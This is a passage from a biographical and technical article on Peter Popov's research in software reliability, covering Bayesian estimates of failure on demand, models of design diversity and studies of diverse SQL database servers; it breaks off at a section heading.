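# Peter Popov, software reliability researcher at City, University of London

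## Who is Peter Popov, and how did he come to software dependability?

Peter Popov is a Bulgarian-born computer engineer who works on software dependability, the study of how far people can justifiably trust a computer system. Dependability covers reliability, safety, availability and security. Popov is Reader in Systems Dependability at the Centre for Software Reliability, a research group at City St George's, University of London, which he joined in 1997. Reader is a British academic rank just below professor. In a webinar biography, City, University of London (2024) described him as known for probability models of dependability, especially for systems that run separately written versions of a program side by side (design diversity). His current research on autonomous vehicles began at an Intel-funded institute that he joined in October 2019, according to the Centre's *News*.

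Most of this work addresses the practical question of what evidence would justify an estimate of how likely a program is to fail. A regulator deciding whether a program may guard a nuclear reactor needs both the estimate and a reason to believe it. In *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the slides for a keynote in April 2026, Popov (2026) raised the same question about cars, asking how anyone can demonstrate that a self-driving vehicle is safe enough to join regular traffic.

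### Putting a number on software failure

A fault is a defect in the software, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that happens when some input triggers the fault. If the code of a reactor's protection system mishandles one unusual combination of temperature and pressure, the fault is there from the first day, but the system fails only when the plant produces that combination. Software does not wear out as a pump does, but it still makes sense to speak of its chance of failing, because nobody knows exactly which faults remain in the program or which inputs will arrive next.

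The usual reliability measure for a system that acts only when something goes wrong is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails the next time it is needed. A pfd of 0.001 means an average of one failure per thousand demands.

That figure depends on both the program and how it is used. As Popov puts it in his slides, "The most reliable and safest artifact is the one no one uses." Suppose a protection system fails on 1 in 10,000 demands of a common kind and on 1 in 100 of a rare kind. If the rare kind makes up a tenth of all demands, the pfd is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.0011. If the plant changes its routine and the rare kind grows to three tenths, the pfd almost triples to about 0.0031, even though the code is the same. Engineers call this mix of conditions, with the likelihood of each, the operational profile. The standard definition of reliability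 in *Software Reliability Theory* also applies to a specified environment.

Popov mostly uses Bayesian inference to estimate a pfd from test results. The assessor states a belief about the pfd as a probability distribution (the prior), then updates it with observed data to get the posterior. His slides use beta priors, which make the arithmetic easy. If the prior is Beta(*a*, *b*) and the system fails on *r* of *n* demands, the posterior is Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*), and the expected pfd is (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). One prior in the slides, Beta(1, 400), is for the chance of an accident in a mile of driving under one set of conditions. The same prior can be used for a protection system if the test demands follow the operational profile and are independent of one another, and the program stays the same throughout.

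| Evidence | Distribution | Expected pfd | Probability that the pfd is below 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | Beta(1, 400) | 0.0025 | 33% |
| 500 demands, no failure | Beta(1, 900) | 0.0011 | 59% |
| 500 demands, 1 failure | Beta(2, 899) | 0.0022 | 23% |

After a single failure, the expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) is still slightly lower than at the start, but the claim that the pfd is below 0.001 is less credible than before any testing. The system would need about 2,600 demands without a failure to reach 95% confidence in that claim, and nearly 30,000 to reach the same confidence in a pfd below 0.0001.

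The prior also affects the result. Beta(1, 400) is what an assessor would believe after starting with every pfd equally likely and then seeing 399 demands without a failure. Using it as a prior therefore credits the program with successes that nobody saw. This is sometimes justified, for example by a record of similar products, but the assessor has to provide the justification, and much of the argument over Bayesian assessment is about how to do that.

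### From Kiev to Sofia

According to his staff profile at City St George's, University of London, Popov graduated in computer engineering from the National Technical University in Kiev (KPI) in 1982. He then headed research and development at Disk Memory Units in Bulgaria until 1985, when he returned to Kiev for a doctorate. He received the Soviet Candidate of Sciences degree, roughly a PhD, in 1989.

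The awarding institution is unclear. The profile's biographical paragraph gives it as "the same University", meaning KPI, but the list of qualifications gives the Kiev National University of Technologies and Design, a separate institution. An older copy of the profile on the Centre for Software Reliability's website contains the same contradiction, so it is not recent.

Popov was an associate professor at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences from 1990 to 1997. His profile lists the academy's Institute of Information and Communication Technologies, but his 1995 conference paper gives his affiliation as the Institute of Computer and Communication Systems in Sofia. The first is probably a later name for the same institute or the name of its successor.

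Popov has left no known account of why he took up software dependability, and his profile does not list the subject of his doctorate. The papers he wrote in Sofia are the best evidence of his move into the field. In October 1995, at a symposium on software reliability in Toulouse, he and Krassimir Djambazov, a colleague from the institute, presented experiments on how testing affects reliability. Their paper, *The effect of testing on the reliability of single version and 1-out-of-2* (Djambazov and Popov, 1995), used a simulator of programs that contain design faults. Because the experimenter has planted the faults, he or she can work out the true reliability at every stage, which nobody can do for a real program. However, the results carry over to real programs only as far as the planted faults resemble the ones programmers make.

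Two of their three topics concerned a single program. They varied the testing profile, which is how often testers try each kind of input, and tracked how reliability changed during testing. They also varied the size of the faults. Almost any testing soon reveals a large fault, one that many inputs trigger, but a small one can survive a long campaign. If testers rarely try the inputs that trigger it and users often need those inputs, the fault can keep causing failures in service despite an excellent test record.

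The third topic was a 1-out-of-2 system, which has two channels and fails only if both fail on the same demand. Djambazov and Popov compared three ways of testing the two programs: individually, "in coalition" and back to back. In back-to-back testing, both programs get the same input and the tester looks for disagreement, which saves working out the right answer beforehand. But if both programs give the same wrong answer, the tester sees no disagreement, so the method can miss faults that would make the whole system fail.

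His next paper, which he wrote alone, was about predicting reliability while a program is still improving. The calculation in the table above does not apply here, because it assumes that nobody repairs the program during the test. Reliability growth models start from the times between successive failures. These times should lengthen as testers find and remove faults, and the model extrapolates the trend. In practice the times vary widely, and a long one may reflect either a better program or luck. *The Effect of Interfailure Time Variability on the Software Reliability Growth Modelling* (Popov, 1996), presented at a European conference on dependable computing in Taormina, examined how this variation affects the models.

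By then he already had a link with the London group. A chapter by Djambazov and Popov on simulating design faults appeared in *Safety and reliability of software based systems*, edited by Shaw (1997). The book is the proceedings of a workshop that the Centre for Software Reliability held in Bruges in September 1995, a month before the Toulouse symposium and two years before Popov moved to London. Whether the workshop led to the job is not on record, but he was clearly working on the kind of problem the Centre studied before he joined it. In 2004 Popov and Littlewood returned to the question of the Toulouse paper in *The effect of testing on reliability of fault-tolerant software*.

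### The Centre for Software Reliability

Bev Littlewood, Popov's co-author in 2004, founded the Centre in 1983 at what was then City University, London. The university became City, University of London in 2016 and City St George's in 2024, when it merged with St George's, a medical university in south London. All three names appear on Popov's work.

The Centre for Software Reliability says it exists because society increasingly depends on computer-based systems for tasks in which failure has serious consequences, so someone must be able to assess how dependable those systems are. Its researchers concentrate on systematic failures, which come from design mistakes. Installing a spare, the traditional engineering remedy, does little to prevent these failures because a second copy of a program has the same faults as the first. The researchers have applied their work to nuclear reactors, medical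 equipment and autonomous vehicles, among other systems. They emphasize stating how uncertain a probability is, and argue that safety assessments go wrong when people treat estimates as certain.

Littlewood is a statistician. His profile at City St George's, University of London lists a 1973 paper on a Bayesian reliability growth model, published more than two decades before Popov's own paper on growth models. He directed the Centre until he semi-retired in 2003, and has been emeritus professor since 2018. Between 1990 and 2005 he sat on the UK's Nuclear Safety Advisory Committee, where he took part in the controversy over the first software-based protection system for a British power reactor. In 2007 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Harlan D. Mills Award for applying rigorous probability and statistics to software engineering.

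Lorenzo Strigini came from electronic engineering. He took his degree at Pisa in 1980 and spent most of his early career at an institute of Italy's National Research Council, according to City St George's, University of London's *Lorenzo Strigini*. He joined the Centre in 1995, became professor of systems engineering in 1999 and directed the Centre from 2012 to 2024. He specialises in fault tolerance, the design of systems that keep working when a part fails, and in how to assess it. He uses probability largely to find errors in people's reasoning about safety.

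Popov arrived as a research fellow in 1997, and within a year he and Strigini were publishing together on diverse systems. He became lecturer in 2000, senior lecturer in 2003 and reader in 2007, and has held that rank since. He is also Associate Dean (International) in the School of Science and Technology. He was listed in that post on the staff list of City, University of London in April 2024 and on his profile in July 2026.

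Popov was a visiting scientist at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, at Duke University and at LAAS-CNRS, a French state laboratory in Toulouse. The records differ on where he visited in Italy. His current profile lists the University of Florence, the 2024 webinar biography lists the University Federico II in Naples, and his older profile lists neither. He may well have visited both. The records give no dates for any of his visiting posts.

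### Students and Ukrainian colleagues

Popov's profile lists five doctoral students. Their topics shifted as his own research did, from web services and infrastructure towards vehicles. Shahedeh Abdolhossein Khani, whom he co-supervised from 2013 to 2017, worked on adaptable web services. Oleksandr Netkachov, a part-time student from 2015 to 2021 with Popov as first supervisor, developed methods for assessing systems through large simulations, and also worked at the Centre as a research fellow. The three who started in 2020 and 2021 all chose autonomous systems. Popov was first supervisor to Matthew Stewart, on safety assurance for systems with machine-learning components, and to Aria Kosari, on the resilience of communicating vehicles to cyber-attack. He was second supervisor to Robab Aghazadeh Chakherlou, on the safety of autonomous vehicles.

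Popov has also kept up research ties with Ukraine. He has published with Vyacheslav Kharchenko since 2004, when they wrote about web services whose components change while the service is running. Between 2012 and 2014, they and others examined the mathematical software that engineers use to calculate availability, the share of time a system is working. These calculations often model a system as moving between working and failed states at given rates. When failures are years apart and repairs take minutes, the rates differ so much that a numerical solver can give wrong results, and two engineers using the same model in different software may get different answers. Popov and Kharchenko's latest joint papers, from 2025 and 2026 with Artem Abakumov, are about the cybersecurity of drones.

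Popov's work with Tetiana Hovorushchenko is more recent and covers a wider range of topics. Since 2020, they and two other colleagues have repeatedly written the preface to the proceedings of a workshop on information technology and security in Khmelnytskyi, in western Ukraine. The series continued after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Their joint papers include one on controlling the lights in a smart house and one on detecting leftover defects in medical software. Only the second is close to Popov's main field.

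Counts of his publications need care because three of the 24 journal articles on his profile are prefaces, and two more appear to belong to another Peter Popov, an applied mathematician with a doctorate in aerospace engineering from Texas A&M University. The two are easy to confuse because the mathematician also worked in Sofia, according to the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences' *Peter Popov*. Automatic indexes mix them up too. The total of 51 papers and about 1,200 citations in Rankless' *Peter Popov* includes work with Dimitris Lagoudas, the mathematician's co-author, so it doesn't measure the software researcher's influence.

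## What did he, Littlewood and Strigini find about protecting a system with two different programs?

Design diversity can protect a system when one version of its software fails, because a version written by a separate team may not share the same faults. In a reactor protection system, either version can trigger a shutdown, an arrangement called a 1-out-of-2 system. Airbus uses diverse software in the flight controls of the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it judged that keeping teams apart would restrict the communication between software and system engineers that catches mistakes in the requirements.

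If each version fails once in a thousand demands and the failures are independent, the pair fails once in a million. Confirming that figure with 99% confidence by testing the finished system would take about 4.6 million demands without a failure, so it matters a great deal whether an assessor is justified in assuming independence.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that versions fail independently in 1986. Their programmers wrote 27 versions of a program that looks for an incoming missile in radar echoes, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. They ran every version on a million random test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues reworked the published data in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (2014). A single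 version failed on 0.0702% of cases on average, and a pair with one version from each university failed on 0.00109%. The pair failed 64 times less often than a single version, but 30 times more often than it would have if the versions failed independently.

### The difficulty function

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained the pattern in 1985, and Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended their model in 1989. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini described both models and discussed what the models mean for assessors.

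Teams working from one specification could write many different versions of a program, each with its own probability of being produced. The difficulty of a demand *x*, written θ(*x*), is the chance that a version picked at random with these probabilities fails on *x*. If 30 teams in 100 would mishandle a certain combination of pressure and temperature, its difficulty is 0.3.

For a demand *X* drawn from the operational profile, the mean pfd of one version is E[θ(*X*)], the average difficulty. Now take two versions from teams that had no contact. On a fixed demand *x* their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². The mean joint pfd is the average of that square over all demands. Since the variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean,

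mean joint pfd = E[θ(*X*)²] = (E[θ(*X*)])² + Var(θ(*X*)).

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a demand would be the square of the mean probability of failure. The actual probability also includes the variance in difficulty across demands. Variance is never negative, so assuming independence is too optimistic unless every demand is equally difficult.

Suppose half of all demands have difficulty 0 and the other half 0.02. The mean is 0.01, so if two versions failed independently, their joint probability of failure on demand (pfd) would be 0.0001. It is actually 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.0004, or 0.0002. If one version fails, the demand must have come from the hard half, so the chance that the other version fails rises from 0.01 to 0.02. In a less even example, Littlewood and colleagues put nearly all the difficulty into 1% of demands. The mean pfd is then 0.0058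 for one version and 0.0037 for a pair, so the second program removes little more than a third of the failures. If failures were independent, the pair's pfd would be 0.0000336.

Littlewood and Miller allowed the two teams to use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The same steps then give

mean joint pfd = E[θ_A(*X*)] × E[θ_B(*X*)] + Cov(θ_A(*X*), θ_B(*X*)),

and a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Let method A have difficulty 0.001 on one half of demands and 0.019 on the other, and let B have the reverse. Each still has a mean of 0.01, but the joint pfd is 0.000019, about five times better than independence. If each method were perfect on its strong half, the versions would never fail together.

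Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental data. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues called the second experiment rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

### From the average pair to a particular pair

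The difficulty function describes averages over hypothetical programs, but a power station buys one particular pair. Popov and Strigini addressed this difference in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (1998) and *The Reliability of Diverse Systems* (2001). The second paper models how faults get into programs. Such a model starts from a list of possible faults, each with a probability *p* of ending up in a version and a size *q*, the share of demands on which it causes a failure. If different faults affect different demands, a pair fails only where both versions contain the same fault, which happens with probability *p*² for each fault.

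Take ten possible faults, each with *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.001:

| | One version | 1-out-of-2 pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean pfd | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Chance that no fault can make the system fail | 35% | 90% |

The bottom row of the table can matter more than the top one. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues pointed out that the mean pfd gives the expected number of failures over many demands, but the owner of a safety system usually wants to know the chance that it will never fail in its lifetime. Over 10,000 demands, a system known to have a pfd of exactly 0.0001 has a 63% chance of failing at least once. For a pair from the table, with the same mean pfd, the chance is about 10%, because nine pairs in ten have no fault in common.

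These figures assume that faults occur independently of one another. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), Dewi Daniels and Nick Tudor, two British software safety engineers, wrote that the assumption's only basis is that it makes the mathematics tractable. They cited evidence that defects cluster, including a numerical library in which typically 80% of components had none. The criticism is fair. Clustering within a version changes the 35% and the 90%, but not the two mean pfds in the table, which require only that the two teams be independent of each other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini had already written in 2001 that many of these results serve only to improve understanding and give no simple recipe for design.

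### Would one better program be a better buy?

A second program costs money that could be spent on testing the first. In 1997 Les Hatton argued for using several versions. He estimated from Knight and Leveson's data that a majority vote among three is 5 to 9 times more reliable than a single version. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini replied in *N-version design versus one good version* (2000) that nobody can be sure diversity is worth its cost without measuring how strongly the versions' failures depend on each other. They took Hatton to mean that diversity is always the cheaper option, but Daniels and Tudor rightly object that his claim was more cautious.

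In the table's example, the second version cut the mean pfd tenfold. Testing a single version on realistic demands, and correctly repairing every fault that appears, achieves the same reduction once each fault has had a 90% chance of appearing. For faults of size 0.001 that takes about 2,300 demands, which may well cost less than a second program. For faults of size 0.0001 it takes about 23,000, while the second version still gives a tenfold reduction. Diversity therefore becomes more attractive as the remaining faults get smaller, as long as the teams do not tend to share those small faults.

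Littlewood and colleagues reached a similar position in their survey. They thought the case for a single version was strongest where managers can freely move effort from one version to another. They thought it was weakest where the developers have already made every useful improvement to each version, or where the builder is combining finished products, as in Popov's later study of database servers. They also cited an experiment carried out to commercial standards, in which a second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures. The second version could be simpler than the first, so it need not have doubled the cost.

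*Modeling the Effects of Combining Diverse Software Fault Detection Techniques* (2000), by Littlewood, Popov, Strigini and Nick Shryane, applied the difficulty argument to the search for faults in a single program. Suppose a review misses half of the faults 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so that one review misses 50% of faults on average. Two such reviews together miss 41%, because the second tends to miss the same faults as the first. If they were independent, they would miss 25%. Replacing the second review with a technique that has the opposite weakness would reduce this to 9%.

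Popov and Littlewood's 2004 paper extended the two-version model to programs that improve through debugging. If both teams use the same test cases, any demand missing from the set goes untested in both programs, which links their failures in a way the original model does not include. Peter Bishop, a colleague at the Centre, later modelled the same problem with a list of possible faults. According to Adelard's *Research papers*, he found that under certain assumptions a common test strategy could leave the proportion of shared faults unchanged, while different strategies would probably reduce it. But using separate test sets loses the saving from back-to-back testing, which requires both programs to run the same inputs.

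### Making the versions differ on purpose

Separate teams may still think alike, so a project manager can force diversity by requiring different programming languages, designs or test methods. Littlewood and Miller proved that, for a 1-out-of-*n* system and methods that are equally good on average, the best choice is to use all the available methods as evenly as possible. With five versions and methods A, B and C, AABBC is better than AAABC. In a 2-out-of-3 system, which needs two working versions, the theorem does not hold and mixing methods can make the system worse.

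Methods are rarely equally good. If B produces much poorer programs than A, an AB pair can be worse than two versions made with A, however different the methods' weak spots are. Popov, Stankovic and Strigini studied how much forcing achieves in practice in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* (2012), using a large population of existing programs written for several problems. They formed pairs under various rules about how the two programs had to differ, alone and in combination, and compared the joint pfd with that of pairs left to differ by chance. Some combinations of rules did much better than chance, but the gains varied widely between rules and between problems. The researchers rejected the principle that more diversity is always better.

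Large collections of programs make such comparisons possible. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) analysed 36,123 programs written to one specification. Such collections are less realistic, however, because few safety-critical programs resemble short solutions to a set problem.

Because the results vary this much, a manager cannot know beforehand which method will suit a project. Popov and colleagues showed in 2014 that forcing is still a robust choice if the manager wants to limit the worst case. For averages, this follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that the mean joint pfd of an AB pair can never exceed that of the worse single-method pair, AA or BB. A manager who doesn't know which method is better can therefore build one version with each and avoid the risk of using the worse method twice.

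They also warned against applying numbers from experiments to other programs. If both universities in Knight and Leveson's study had produced versions 100 times more reliable, the pair's probability of failure on demand could be estimated in two ways, with no theoretical reason to prefer either. It would be about 10⁻⁹ if its ratio to the value expected from independent failures stayed the same, or about 10⁻⁷ if the improvement over a single version stayed the same.

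### Assessing the pair that exists

Once both programs are finished, the assessor can test them together and record whether both versions succeed, only A fails, only B fails, or both fail on each demand. In *Assessment of the Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (2000), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini studied how to use these records and found it hard to choose a prior that represents what an expert believes. For example, the Dirichlet distribution is the natural extension of the beta prior to four outcomes, but under it the expected probability that both versions fail on a demand, after testing, depends only on the number of joint failures and the total number of demands. If those two numbers are fixed, the assessor gets the same estimate whether A failed alone fifty times or never, and so gains nothing from watching the versions separately.

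In *Estimating Bounds on the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (2003), Popov, Strigini, John May and Silke Kuball showed how to bound the pair's reliability using data on each version, broken down by class of demand. Suppose half of demands arise in normal running and half during maintenance. Version A fails on 0.0001 of the demands in normal running and 0.02 of those in maintenance, and version B has the reverse rates. Each version's overall probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about 0.01, and from that alone the assessor can conclude only that the pair's pfd is no worse than 0.01. But within each class, the versions cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, so the joint pfd is at most 0.0001. The assessor has to trust the figures for each class and the share of demands that falls in it, but does not have to assume that the versions fail independently.

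With the same data, the pair's pfd would be 0.000002 if failures were independent within each class. Littlewood and colleagues suggested that a regulator treat such a figure as the lowest pfd a developer may claim, because even within a class, the demands more likely to make one version fail are usually more likely to make the other fail too.

Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood, Popov, Povyakalo and Strigini published a bound in 2014 for a protection system with one hardware-only channel and one that runs software. Engineers often know how hardware reliability varies with the type of demand, but for software they may have only an overall probability of failure on demand (pfd). The researchers therefore conservatively assumed that the software fails on the demands where the hardware is least reliable. For example, if the hardware fails with probability 0.01 on a rare 1% of demands and 0.0001 on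 the rest, and the software has a pfd of 0.001, the worst case is that all the software failures occur on the rare demands. The system's pfd is then 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001. This is 50 times higher than the 0.0000002 that independence would give, but 20 times lower than the pfd of the hardware alone.

To use it, an assessor must accept the overall figure for the software and the hardware figures for each class, and must believe that the two channels fail independently within a class. That belief is reasonable if the hardware fails only through physical breakdown and the stress on it is constant across the class. A design mistake in the hardware would undermine that belief.

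Popov's 2021 paper, *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, concerns two software channels, one of which is "probably perfect", meaning that it is simple or well verified enough that it may contain no faults. Littlewood and John Rushby had worked out the basic argument for such systems, which makes the worst-case assumption that the second channel, if imperfect, fails whenever the ordinary one does. If the ordinary channel has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 and there is a 5% chance that the other is imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 0.001 × 0.05, or 0.00005. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether a program is perfect does not vary from demand to demand, so variation in the difficulty of demands cannot make the two probabilities dependent.

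An assessor must therefore give a probability above zero that one channel will never fail, and needs evidence about the pfd of the other. If both numbers are uncertain, the product of the two best estimates can be too low, because one misunderstanding of the requirements could make the ordinary channel worse and the "perfect" one imperfect. If the assessor can state only the two averages, the worst case is 0.001, no better than the ordinary channel alone. To be conservative, the assessor has to state which further beliefs rule that case out. Conservative Bayesian inference, also used for autonomous vehicles, finds the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs.

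### The dispute over reliability statistics

Daniels and Tudor's main criticism went beyond diversity. They argued that most software has no stable probability of failure to estimate, and that the usual calculation wrongly treats each run like a toss of the same coin. Their counterexample is a program whose counter overflows on the 65,536th run, so it works 65,535 times and then fails with certainty. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for about 35,000 hours without failing and then failed on the next leap day. Standards bodies also disagree. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, while the aviation standard DO-178C offers no guidance on reliability models because its drafters did not trust the results.

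Littlewood and Strigini, of the Centre, had answered the general point before the attack, in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000). They agreed that a program that fails on an input will always fail on it, given the same internal state and timing, but argued that probability is still necessary because the faults and inputs are unknown. This answers the claim that software is too deterministic for statistics, but not the counter example, where the chance of failure changes from run to run.

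For that case the definition of a demand matters. Littlewood and colleagues define one as the whole sequence of readings that the software must handle, and apply the coin-toss model mainly to protection systems, whose demands may be months apart. For software that runs continuously, they advise treating a whole flight or a long period of operation as one demand. Even that approach would fail if a counter carried over from one flight to the next, unless the tests reproduced it. All these methods require testing under the conditions of use, which was not done in the case of the leap-year fault. The fault is still a practical warning, because a tester can easily overlook such a condition.

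The two sides disagree less than the title of the 2022 paper suggests. Daniels and Tudor accept that the coin-toss assumption may hold for a simple safety interlock that keeps no memory, which is similar to the reactor protection systems in Popov's papers. They also agree with Littlewood and Strigini that testing cannot demonstrate the extreme reliability demanded of flight controls. They would rely instead on mathematical proof of the code, better requirements and the record of DO-178. By their account, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to that standard failed to implement its requirements. But relying on that record means inferring future safety from past operation, which requires many of the assumptions they criticise.

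Littlewood and Strigini replied the same year in the same journal with a letter, *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, which Popov did not sign. In 2023 Kizito Salako, a co-author of Popov's, and Xingyu Zhao examined one of the disputed assumptions, that tests are statistically independent. They showed that a conservative Bayesian assessment can do without this assumption if the assessor builds doubt about it into the calculation.

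## What did his research projects produce, and what part has he had in the SAFECOMP conferences?

Popov spent much of the 2000s studying whether software diversity works when an organisation buys two finished products that do the same job. Many organisations can afford this, but few can pay two teams to write the same program. His other projects dealt with failures that spread between connected networks and with the effect of cyber-attacks on safety.

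His profile at City St George's, University of London lists four projects but not their dates, their funders or his role in them. DISPO is part of a series of studies on diversity that the Centre for Software Reliability carried out for the nuclear industry. ReSIST was a European research network on resilient computing. IRRIIS was a European project on risks in connected infrastructures, and AFTER was another on the vulnerability of power grids. Two more projects appear in his publications. DOTS, on off-the-shelf software, was funded by the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, and AQUAS was on safety and security.

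City, University of London credited this work to ten researchers, including Popov, in *Reducing risk in computer-based systems by using a "claims, arguments evidence" framework*, a submission to the UK's 2021 assessment of university research. One industrial effect it reported was at Radiy, a Ukrainian supplier of control equipment for nuclear plants. The company acknowledged in a letter that City's modelling had influenced its decision to offer products with design diversity. The letter is not neutral, because one of its two sources was Kharchenko, Popov's long-standing co-author, who also works for Radiy.

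### Two database products instead of one

A database server stores records and answers requests written in a language called SQL. Operators usually protect against failure by keeping copies of the data on several machines that run the same product, so that another machine takes over if one crashes. This works when a failing server stops or reports an error, but it gives little protection when the server returns a wrong answer, because the other machines have the same software fault and may store the same wrong value.

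In *Fault Diversity among Off-The-Shelf SQL Database Servers* (2004), Ilir Gashi (a colleague at the Centre), Popov and Strigini examined whether different database products would fail together. They collected 181 reports of known bugs in four products: 55 for Interbase, 57 for PostgreSQL, 51 for Microsoft SQL Server and 18 for Oracle. Each report came with a script that should reproduce the failure. The researchers ran each script on the product with the reported bug, then translated it into the other products' versions of SQL and ran it on those.

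The scripts reproduced a failure in the original product for 152 of the 181 bugs. Only 12 bugs made a second product fail too, and none affected three. In four of those 12 cases, both products failed in the same way without an error message, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the failure. The figure of 12 overstates how often the products shared a fault, because five of the Microsoft scripts failed on PostgreSQL 7.0.0 due to one separate PostgreSQL bug, which its developers had fixed by release 7.0.3.

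Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2007), in *Fault Tolerance via Diversity for Off-The-Shelf Products*, added 92 reports on newer releases of PostgreSQL and of Firebird, the open-source successor to Interbase. Five of these bugs made two products fail, and again none affected three. The researchers also tested whether an old and a new release of one product would protect each other:

| Pair | Bugs that made at least one fail | Bugs that made both fail |
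| --- | --- | --- |
| Interbase 6.0 and Firebird 1.0 | 84 | 57 |
| PostgreSQL 7.0 and 7.2 | 93 | 35 |
| Firebird 1.0 and PostgreSQL 7.2 | 65 | 2 |
| Interbase 6.0 and PostgreSQL 7.0 | 77 | 1 |

Running two releases of one product protects against bugs much less than running two different products, but it can still help during an upgrade. Fifteen of the bugs reported for PostgreSQL 7.2 affected functions that had worked correctly in version 7.0. A user who ran both releases for a while could have caught these.

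One of the shared bugs affects an ordinary update. A table has the values 0, 1 and 2 in a column that must not contain duplicates, and a user tries to add 2 to each value. The result, 2, 3 and 4, is valid, but PostgreSQL and Firebird rejected the update because they checked for duplicates after changing each row, and the first new value matched the 2 that had not yet been changed. Oracle and Microsoft SQL Server handled the update correctly.

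Of the 152 bugs reproduced in the first study, 98 produced incorrect results, many without an error message, and only 26 crashed the server. Standard replication assumes that servers fail by crashing, so it misses a large class of faults that users had reported.

### What bug reports cannot show

Gashi and colleagues explained why the data do not show that a pair of products would avoid more than nine failures in ten. A bug report records that a fault exists, but not how often it causes a failure. Suppose a product has 50 known bugs and shares two of them with its partner. The pair avoids 96% of the product's failures if every bug causes failures equally often, but only 10% if the two shared bugs cause nine tenths of the failures.

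Users also report some failures more readily than others. A crash is obvious, while a wrong figure in one record may go unnoticed for months. The researchers thought bug reports therefore probably understate the value of diversity, since subtle failures are the ones that comparing two products would catch. Each organisation has its own operational profile, so a bug that rarely affects most users may affect one of them every day.

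The sample also has gaps. The study includes only 18 Oracle reports because most lacked a script. Of the 181 bugs, 70 involved features that only one of the four products had. A company running two products would have to give up such features, so these bugs don't show how well the pair would perform.

Testing could in principle supply the missing failure rates, but by 2004 the team had run a few million queries without seeing a failure. They recommended a diverse pair as a precaution for users who would suffer badly from errors, need mostly standard SQL and do not update their data too heavily. The recommendation is reasonable given the evidence, because it does not depend on knowing the size of the benefit.

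In *Rephrasing Rules for Off-The-Shelf SQL Database Servers*, Gashi and Popov studied a cheaper defence for users who want to keep a single product. SQL usually offers several ways to write the same request, so software can rephrase one and send it again. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. Gashi and colleagues reported that the rephrasing rules would tolerate at least 60% of the bugs in their studies.

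### The patents and the cost in speed

Running two products together is harder than running two copies of one. Suppose two customers try to change the same record at the same moment. One product may let customer A go first and make B wait, while the other does the reverse. Each customer is then waiting for the other, and neither product can detect the deadlock because each tracks only its own queue.

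Popov and Vladimir Stankovic patented a way round this in *Database Replication* (2014). Stankovic, another colleague at the Centre, had written a study there in 2008 on the performance of diverse databases. Their software sits between the customers and the two products and sends every operation to both at once. It switches on a setting called NOWAIT in only one product. When that product detects a conflict, it immediately reports an error instead of making the second customer wait. The software can then cancel that customer's transaction on both products and let the first customer's transaction finish. If both products had the setting on, they might reject different customers, and both transactions would be lost.

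City University owns the US patent, which dates from July 2014, although Popov's profile gives 2012. The profile also lists a European patent. The inventors were trying to avoid the delay in earlier designs, which sent each change to one server first and to the others afterwards. If a change takes 10 milliseconds on one product and 12 on the other, making it on each in turn takes 22 milliseconds, while making it on both at once takes 12.

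More than a decade later, Popov and Stankovic (2025), in *Diverse Database Replication Based on Snapshot Isolation*, measured the overhead of this protection. Their system, DivSQL, paired PostgreSQL with either Firebird or an unnamed commercial product. In its cautious mode, it passes the faster answer to the customer immediately but compares both answers before making any change permanent. If they differ, it cancels the transaction. With only two products, it can detect a problem but cannot determine which answer is right. A faster mode sends some read requests to only one product, so it cannot check those answers.

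They used TPC-C, a standard test that imitates order processing, on PostgreSQL and the commercial product:

| Test | Cautious mode | Faster mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 customers: average delay compared with PostgreSQL alone | 20% longer | 9% longer |
| 100 customers: transactions per minute compared with PostgreSQL without any replication software | 13% fewer | 9% fewer |
| 100 customers: transactions cancelled | 8.4% | 5.6% |

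With 50 customers, the cautious mode completed 6% fewer transactions per minute than PostgreSQL alone. That loss is modest, but the two products were similar in speed. The slower product limits the cautious mode, so a pair with a larger difference in speed would lose more. Popov and Stankovic thought that cancelling 8.4% of transactions would be unacceptable in most applications, although they had made the test harsher by cutting the customers' pauses to about a tenth of the standard length.

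The comparison found no wrong answers during the measured runs, but it did report the mismatch when the researchers deliberately started the two databases with different contents. The experiment measured the overhead of diversity and confirmed that the check works, but the evidence that diversity helps still comes mainly from the bug studies of 2004 and 2007, which covered products that are now more than 20 years old.

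Popov and Stankovic also proposed a mode that would combine the other two using Bayesian inference. The system would compare answers to each type of request until the answers had agreed often enough, then check that type less closely. They had not yet built this mode.

### Failures that spread between networks

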